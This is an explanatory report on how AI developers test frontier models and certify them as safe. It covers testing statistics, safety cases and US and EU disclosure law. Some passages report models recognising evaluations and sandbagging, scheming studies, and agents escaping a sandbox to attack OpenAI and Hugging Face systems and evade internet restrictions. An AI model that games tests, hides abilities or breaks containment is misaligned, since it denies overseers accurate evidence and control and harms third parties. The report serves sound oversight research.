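Due diligence should be proportionate to the possible harm, and the same method gives the number of trials this requires. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Kaur calculates that this regulator would need 915 trials without a failure to accept that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. If both rates were a hundred times lower, the regulator would need 92,097. Kaur acknowledges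 that the mathematics is elementary and that published estimates of real failure rates are sparse, so the exact figures depend on assumptions.

### Why real tests fall short of the formula

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test writers usually produce many variants of a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse similar ones. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variants per template and ρ measures how alike the answers within a template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 25 variants per template and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three thousand prompts are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. The correction is approximate, but when prompts are similar, a test with no failures is always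 weaker evidence than the number of prompts suggests.

Readers also need to know what the developer counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but counted failures by prompt. Readers can't work out from the card how often an individual response was harmful, even though users receive individual responses.

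*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives newer examples of the same difficulty in its audit of selected developer claims of zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, while Google counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in five to 30 attempts. A reader cannot put any of these numbers straight into the rule of three. The audit also notes that a reported "0%" without the number of trials does not establish that there were no failures, since the developer may have rounded.

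A human expert who sends 100 messages to attack a model has run only one trial, because each message depends on the last reply. Kaur considers counting them as 100 trials the most likely way to misuse the method in the evaluator's favour. One good trial can still be as informative as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose that an expert team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts aimed at failures of one in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that. If the team would also succeed against 85% of safe models, even five failed campaigns would lower the odds by less than that single one. These rates are illustrative, but a developer could estimate the team's success rate against dangerous models by testing the team on a model that the developer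 knows to be dangerous. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the testers succeed against them.

Even 3,000 independent trials would establish little if they did not resemble real use. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. That comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks might be much closer to what real attackers write, but researchers have no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

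A developer also has to decide when to stop testing. If it stops when it feels satisfied or when the launch date arrives, the date can determine the result. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a stopping rule. During testing, testers update an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a failure they have not seen before, and they stop only when the limit falls below a threshold chosen at the start. The method requires independent inputs from one unchanging source. Testers also can't guarantee a useful limit before seeing any data, because a model could have so many different rare failures that new ones keep turning up, which makes the method hard to fit to a launch date fixed months ahead.

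### When the model recognises the test

All of this arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two apart. If a dangerous model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it is about as likely as a safe one to produce a clean result, so that result is hardly any evidence of safety. Running ten times as many trials doesn't help, because each one measures the same test behavior.

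A model may misbehave in a simulation because it concludes that nothing there has consequences, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. It may also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well twelve models recognise tests. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which was which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect recognition. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best:

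| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Li and colleagues also summarise the evidence from 2025, when Needham and colleagues tested nine frontier models and found scores of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 on agent tasks. Their transcripts and questions differed from those used in 2026, so comparing the scores cannot establish a trend. Other 2025 evidence came from what models wrote unprompted. Apollo Research tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, and saw it reason about being tested in up to a third of runs. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% during training.

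*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document recording that at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model for misalignment. The model had frequently said that it was being tested, so the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

A model that can recognise a test might not act on that ability. Li and colleagues measured only the ability, by asking models directly, and had to assume that they answered honestly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) supports the distinction for openly available models. It found three weakly linked traits where people usually speak of one, and only one of 15 correlations between the measures was significant. A developer who reports "low evaluation awareness" should therefore say which trait it measured. Li and colleagues do cite some direct evidence that the ability matters. When researchers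 altered the internal signals linked to test awareness, the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed.

Disguising the tests only partly solves the problem. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed taking real conversations, deleting the last answer and having the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected the judgements, even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend publishing a recognition score beside each safety result, so that readers know which results to discount. Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but they see only what the model writes down, and OpenAI reported that this reasoning had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra.

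### Risk during the testing itself

Models can behave dangerously before any certificate exists. In July 2026 OpenAI was running routine internal tests of cyber ability on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a highly capable research model used only inside the company. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could really do. It ran them in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet and away from its own systems. The models got round the isolation, attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes their actions to attempts to solve the test.

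According to the same report, agents had already used an internal software store in unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. The safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. Leaving them out of the test made the measurement accurate, but it also removed that protection.

No check at release could have prevented this, because one of the two models was not being prepared for release and the harm came from the test itself. The better a developer gets at elicitation, the more it needs containment that does not depend on the model's good behaviour. In its November account of its new practice, OpenAI concludes from the breach that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to break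 out of the containment, and monitors every internal use that involves tools. According to thezvi, containment failed again in September, when an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. It said this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case.

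### How a safety case turns results into an argument

A safety case has to explain how test results add up to a decision, which a system card can fail to do even when it reports hundreds of results. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

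A safety case has at least four parts. In a deliberately small example, a developer wants to claim that its filters stop people from getting help with one kind of attack:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to get this help from the released product succeed |
| Evidence | 3,000 independent attempts on the release version, with no successes |
| Assumptions | The attempts resemble those of real attackers; the scoring catches every success; the model behaves the same when it suspects a test |
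| Conditions that would defeat the claim | An outside tester finds a method that works repeatedly; the model proves good at recognising these tests; the developer loosens the filters or trains the model further |

Safety engineers call the conditions in the last row defeaters. The evidence in this example is respectable, but the argument depends mostly on its assumptions, and each one needs its own support. Writing the assumptions down lets a critic challenge a particular one and ask the developer for a reply. The developer can also use the defeaters to determine what to watch for after release and when the certificate has expired.

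### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The argument has two steps. First, a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human operator and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. Second, tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. If both steps hold, the model cannot cause this harm even if its aims are bad, so DeepMind does not have to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder.

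The most useful public test of this argument is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who want their own case to succeed. They first read the case separately and noted their doubts. Then they checked its scope and logic, and worked out for themselves how a model used inside Google could cause severe harm. They weighed the test evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the original case.

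The reviewers found the first step of DeepMind's argument poorly supported. DeepMind claims that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infers that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

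The accidents damage the claim even though, as DeepMind could object, nobody was scheming in either case. They happened under ordinary oversight and required no stealth, only access to a powerful system and a failure of the usual controls. A misaligned model with the same access might only need to make a change that looks like an honest mistake.

On the second step, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported a narrow conclusion, that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. The tests only weakly supported the conclusion that matters for safety, that the model lacked such stealth in real use. The results on situational awareness had the same weakness. DeepMind also had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging.

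Other gaps came from missing definitions. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and filters, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Ziosi and colleagues place the definition of a system's purpose, boundaries and likely users in the first stage of risk management because the later stages depend on it.

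The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as exploratory research, even after reading it alongside the company's Frontier Safety Framework and the model card. DeepMind could settle this in a sentence. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if it was only a research paper. If DeepMind did rely on it, the company accepted weak evidence for a claim about severe harm.

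The reviewers praised DeepMind for making an unusually explicit argument and for publishing its tests. They also described the gaps as typical of the field. Most developers give outsiders much less to criticise, so this review does not show that DeepMind's certificates are worse than its rivals'.

### Doubts about safety cases

AI safety cases may not be rigorous enough to deserve the name. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The DeepMind reviewers argue that tests of how a model behaves, without knowledge of what happens inside it, cannot on their own give the assurance that a high-stakes release requires. They also want evidence about the organisation and its working methods, as aviation and nuclear regulators do.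 A developer can reasonably reply that an argument with visible weak points is better than a bare statement of low risk. That is a good reason to write safety cases, but not to trust them as much as a safety case for an aircraft.

thezvi raises a different objection, to what he calls "the enumeration pattern", in which a developer lists the ways things could go wrong and answers each one. A dangerous model may find a way that nobody listed. The DeepMind review partly confirms this worry, since the reviewers quickly thought of routes to severe harm that needed no exceptional stealth. They could do so because DeepMind had written its assumptions down. Publication and outside review can lengthen the list, but they cannot prove it complete. thezvi would welcome OpenAI's guidelines if the company carried them out in full, and still doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently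 advanced system.

A third problem is that a company can produce a safety case without the understanding it is supposed to demonstrate. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that a good safety case used to be adequate evidence that its writers understood the system. They see two threats to this: time pressure that reduces scrutiny, and AI-written material that reads coherently without any human having understood it. Barrett also led the DeepMind review.

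Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who decides on the release make a short statement claiming to understand the safety case well enough for that decision, and support the claim with evidence. The person must be able to explain the case, reason from it, predict what would follow if something changed, challenge it and revise it. The statement must also list what the person does not understand and say whether that matters. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios and found that the examination questions improved the safety case. They have not yet tested whether such examinations work on real decision-makers. At a company like OpenAI, the proposal would give outsiders a far better record of the sign-off than a sentence beginning "we believe".

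A thorough review takes time. The DeepMind review took three months and covered a single round of criticism, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. The reviewers do not know whether a faster cycle is possible. They suggest that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, based on the first gaps they noticed, and asked for the missing information. A developer could also save time by reusing one argument for several models and replacing only the evidence, but any errors in the argument would carry over, and a new model might have an ability that makes an old assumption false. OpenAI wrote in November that its new requirements, including safety cases, slow its releases.

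## What the law makes developers state and document before release

Developers write safety cases largely by choice. The documents the law requires are shorter in the United States and closer to a safety case in the European Union. When a large developer releases a frontier model in California, it must have its safety framework and a report on the model's risks on its website that day. New York requires the same from 1 January 2027, plus a filing with a state office. In the EU, a developer that has signed the official code of practice must also give the European Commission a report explaining why it decided to release the model. The US federal government invites developers to submit some models for testing before release, but no federal statute requires them to.

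### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets and tests thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews all of this when deciding whether to deploy a model. The company sets its own thresholds, and the state penalises it for breaking its own rules. This rewards vague drafting, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its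 reasons, so it could loosen a rule, release a model under the new one and explain the change a month later.

By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report. The developer may publish on the day of release, so the law gives outsiders no time to examine the evidence first. Giving a model to a few vetted customers counts as deployment, but giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not.

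Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public has no right to see these summaries.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers must also not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. As worded, the ban covers launch posts, interviews and prospectuses as well as the required documents. Only large developers face a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it.

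The law exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely calls an untested model harmless is acting in good faith, but the statement is probably not reasonable. An executive who repeats a plausible figure while knowing it is wrong is not acting in good faith. The head of safety in the earlier example, who carefully checked a contractor's invented results before signing, would probably be protected.

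The exception therefore comes close to distinguishing an unjustified certificate from a certifier at fault. It does not help against a company that says the risk is low without having tested for it and happens to be right, because its statement about risk is not false. The company could still be liable for claiming tests that it never ran or for breaking its own framework.

A developer might argue that a rival's launch was one of the "circumstances", a word the statute does not define. The better reading is that the word refers to what the developer knew and could have found out, because haste may explain a missing test but does not make the statement better supported.

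The definition of catastrophic risk limits the ban further. It covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, a threshold similar to the one in OpenAI's legal framework. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, an attack in which a hacker directs a model step by step falls outside this definition, however much damage results. Much of the danger that led OpenAI to restrict GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions could fall outside it too.

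The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception and limited some categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act copies most of the text of California's law, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the report at deployment, and the ban on false statements with its exception. A developer that has prepared for California's law will therefore have most of what it needs for New York's.

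New York is stricter in some respects. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. It must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury, within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write rules that require more reporting.

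A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. Unlike a safety licence, the statement contains nothing about whether the model is safe, and the Act gives the office no express power to reject it on safety grounds. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

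### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will be reached. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model from theft. The developer must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

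The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not follow the Code must show that it meets the duties by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, a signatory writes criteria for acceptable risk into its framework in advance. For each systemic risk, it normally defines measurable tiers of capability and adds a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If the risks are unacceptable under its criteria, the signatory must take measures such as holding the model back, restricting it, or adding safeguards and assessing it again. The signatory still chooses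 the criteria, so it could set lenient ones and meet them easily, but the AI Office can compare its decision with the limits it set earlier.

The signatory then sends the AI Office a model report, which must include its reasons for proceeding:

- why the remaining risks are acceptable, and what safety margin the company used;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
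- how the company made the decision, including whether outsiders' views informed it.

The second item covers what safety engineers call defeaters. The third covers a part of the sign-off record that OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards leave out. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it has already given its reasons for proceeding in an interim report. The public may receive only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The exceptions OpenAI claims to updating its reports every six months also come from the Code.

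The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents (Article 91) and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary (Article 92). It can also require the developer to put safeguards in place, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose one, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful developer that turns out to be wrong has some protection here too.

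### Voluntary federal review in the United States

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models are "covered". A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to select. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

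The benchmark measures only cyber ability. Models are tested for biological and chemical risks under separate voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that those three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the three agreed to supply versions with few or no guardrails. This helps testers elicit the models' capabilities, but the government did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what controls would follow a bad result.

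Within days of the order, the government took more forceful action. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). By the end of the month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that officials had applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and calls the resulting system "voluntary" in name only.

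That goes further than the order, which creates no such power. The government used a different law, and two cases in one month do not show how it will treat every release. Still, a developer that has just seen a rival lose its best products has a strong reason to volunteer. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also warned that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

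The administration finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered. When a certificate mentions federal testing, readers therefore have no public standard to compare it with.

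### Bills for mandatory review

The main bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group proposed in the House on 23 July 2026, would make the largest developers publish model cards, manage risks under a framework, report incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

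Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. A developer would generally have to implement the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The deadline limits delay, though an understaffed reviewer would let models through by default.

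Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The DeepLearning.AI article opposes compulsory tests, arguing that they would slow American developers relative to foreign rivals and could help large companies use regulation against open-source competitors.

Neither bill had become law by late November, when a summary of Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* described the federal proposals as still pending. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

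Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory risk frameworks, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under a Republican president. Trump favours letting companies police themselves. The accord he signed with six technology executives in September is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), suggests only that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time". In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still predicted an uphill battle for Democrats. Some states are moving faster. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent audits from 2028.

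### The documents side by side

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | Large frontier developers | Published and in force; changes published within 30 days | The public | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | Frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | By deployment | The public | Same, for large developers only |
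| Summary of internal-use risk (California, New York) | Large frontier developers | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | A state office, in confidence | Same |
| Disclosure statement (New York) | Large frontier developers | Before developing, deploying or operating in the state; renewed every two years | Department of Financial Services | $1,000 a day |
| Notification (EU) | Developers of models with systemic risk | Within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that the model will | Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
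| Technical documentation (EU) | Developers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source ones | Kept up to date | AI Office, on request | Same |
| Safety framework (EU Code) | Signatories | At least two weeks before the model goes on the market | AI Office; a public summary if needed | Same, if the company breaches the Act |
| Model report (EU Code) | Signatories | By market release, with a possible short extension | AI Office; a public summary if needed | Same, if the company breaches the Act |
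| Access to the model (US federal order) | Developers that volunteer | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Federal agencies | None in the order |

### Who signs, and who can stop a release

None of these laws requires a named officer to certify personally that a model is safe, as some countries require executives to do for company accounts. New York's three contacts handle official inquiries and do not certify anything. The EU Code has signatories assign responsibility for systemic risk to particular parts of the organisation and explain how they reached the decision, but the company answers for the report. So none of these laws requires a chief executive who overrules the safety team to sign the resulting statement.

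Neither state law expressly lets a regulator block a model because it is dangerous. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but it does not approve models in advance, and it needs time to gather evidence, so a withdrawal may come too late if the model's weights are downloadable. In the United States, the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that export controls can have the same effect, though that law does not require officials to weigh the developer's safety evidence first.

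### One release in three places

Suppose a developer with revenue of $30 billion a year releases a model in California, New York and the EU on 1 March 2027. The developer has signed the EU Code and used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model, so all three sets of rules apply. Its tests show that the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. This capability crosses a threshold in the developer's framework, and the developer releases the model with filters.

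By then the company has notified the Commission, published its framework and filed its New York statement. On release day it publishes one system card, which serves both states, and sends its model report to the AI Office. It has made these statements:

1. To the public: it has a framework and follows it.
2. To the public: it assessed the model for catastrophic risk, with the results it summarises and the outside help it describes.
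3. To New York: these are its owners and contacts.
4. To the AI Office: the remaining risk is acceptable, for stated reasons and with a stated margin, unless certain conditions arise.

Only the fourth is a certificate in the full sense. The company could comply with both state laws by summarising its tests and safeguards without saying that the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice, developers usually do say something like this, and the ban on misleading statements then applies to that statement.

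Suppose a tester found, two weeks before the launch, that the filters missed one in 20 weapons requests in a particular language. The company kept its launch date, planned to fix the filters later, and wrote in the system card that they stop "nearly all" such requests. The Attorneys General of California and New York could argue that the card was materially misleading. If its writers knew about the test, they could hardly claim good faith. If nobody had told them, the case would depend on whether it was reasonable to publish without asking about test results.

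The Commission could demand the test records and evaluate the filters itself. If the company had left the result out of its model report, negligence would be enough for a fine, provided the Commission also found a breach of the Act. The Commission could also require the company to restrict the model until the filters worked.

The maximum penalty for one violation in California, or for a first violation in New York, would be $1 million, about 18 minutes of the company's revenue. The maximum EU fine would be $900 million, or 11 days of revenue. If delaying the launch by a week would cost more than a few million dollars, the state penalties alone would give the company little financial reason to wait.

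## Where pressure weakens the testing

When a week's delay would cost a developer more than the fine for a misleading certificate, managers have a reason to keep the launch date and fit the tests around it. They rarely need to order anyone to skip a test, because they can set the date before the results are in, give the testers fewer days, or have them start on an unfinished version. They can also give outside evaluators late access, or publish the system card after customers have started using the model. Each of these choices tends to leave evidence, such as mismatched version labels or a gap between the dates of two documents.

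### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation and interpret images, on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), citing anonymous sources, reported in the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that OpenAI picked the date to draw attention away from the AI features Google was about to present. According to one source, the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. They asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches at their request, but this time she told them the date could not move.

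The Washington Post had published a similar account in July 2024. Its sources said that the tests took a single week and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one said.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, gave the Post the company's side, also anonymously. He agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had spent the previous weeks on dry runs and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. In April the representative had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team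 had already tested.

The fallback plan was sensible because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. But it could work only if the tests finished before the launch, and Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had not entirely completed or verified them by then. The safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release. According to their source, a researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, meaning how well a model can change people's minds. Under the rules at the time, a "high" score would have barred the release.

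| Point | Who reported it | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| About a week of testing | Anonymous sources (nine days in Fortune) | Confirmed as one week, and sufficient |
| Little time for the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's representative | Admitted |
| Party invitations before testing | Anonymous sources | Not addressed in the replies the Post printed |
| Date chosen to upstage Google | Anonymous sources | Denied: only internal safety and readiness processes set release dates |
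| Tests unfinished at launch | Anonymous sources | The company "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" |
| Persuasion risk above the limit | One anonymous source | Denied: the later, higher ratings came from a flaw in the tests |

OpenAI also told Fortune that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely, which gave it "confidence in its risk assessment". That is some evidence that the model was safe, but little evidence that the company knew enough in May to say so. Harm from persuasion would also be hard to spot in ordinary use. Spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and said the company would allow more time in future.

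The admitted facts show that the date constrained the tests, whatever the reason for the date. They don't establish that a longer test would have changed the decision. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, have since cited the short testing period in a lawsuit against OpenAI, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*.

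### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that short tests had become normal at OpenAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) cites eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, who said they had "just days" to evaluate new models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and they found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. Testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, said that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

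According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI defended the speed of its testing by citing efficiency gains from automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In these replies, OpenAI did not dispute that testers had only days.

The argument from automation is partly right. A computer can send more fixed prompts in an afternoon than a team could write in a month, and by the rule of three, each run without a failure lowers the upper limit on the rate of common failures. The GPT-4 testers were also working out their methods as they went, so a team that knows where to look might now find the same problem on the first day. Cutting testing from six months to one week therefore doesn't imply that OpenAI has given up 96% of the protection. Automation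 helps least with abilities that nobody has seen before, because nobody has written tests for them. GPT-4's testers made that kind of discovery after two months.

Some tests also take time that faster computers can't reduce. OpenAI had committed to checking for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, custom datasets and outside experts. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a result for a specially trained GPT-4o on one biological task but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires this kind of training and that it documents its methods openly.

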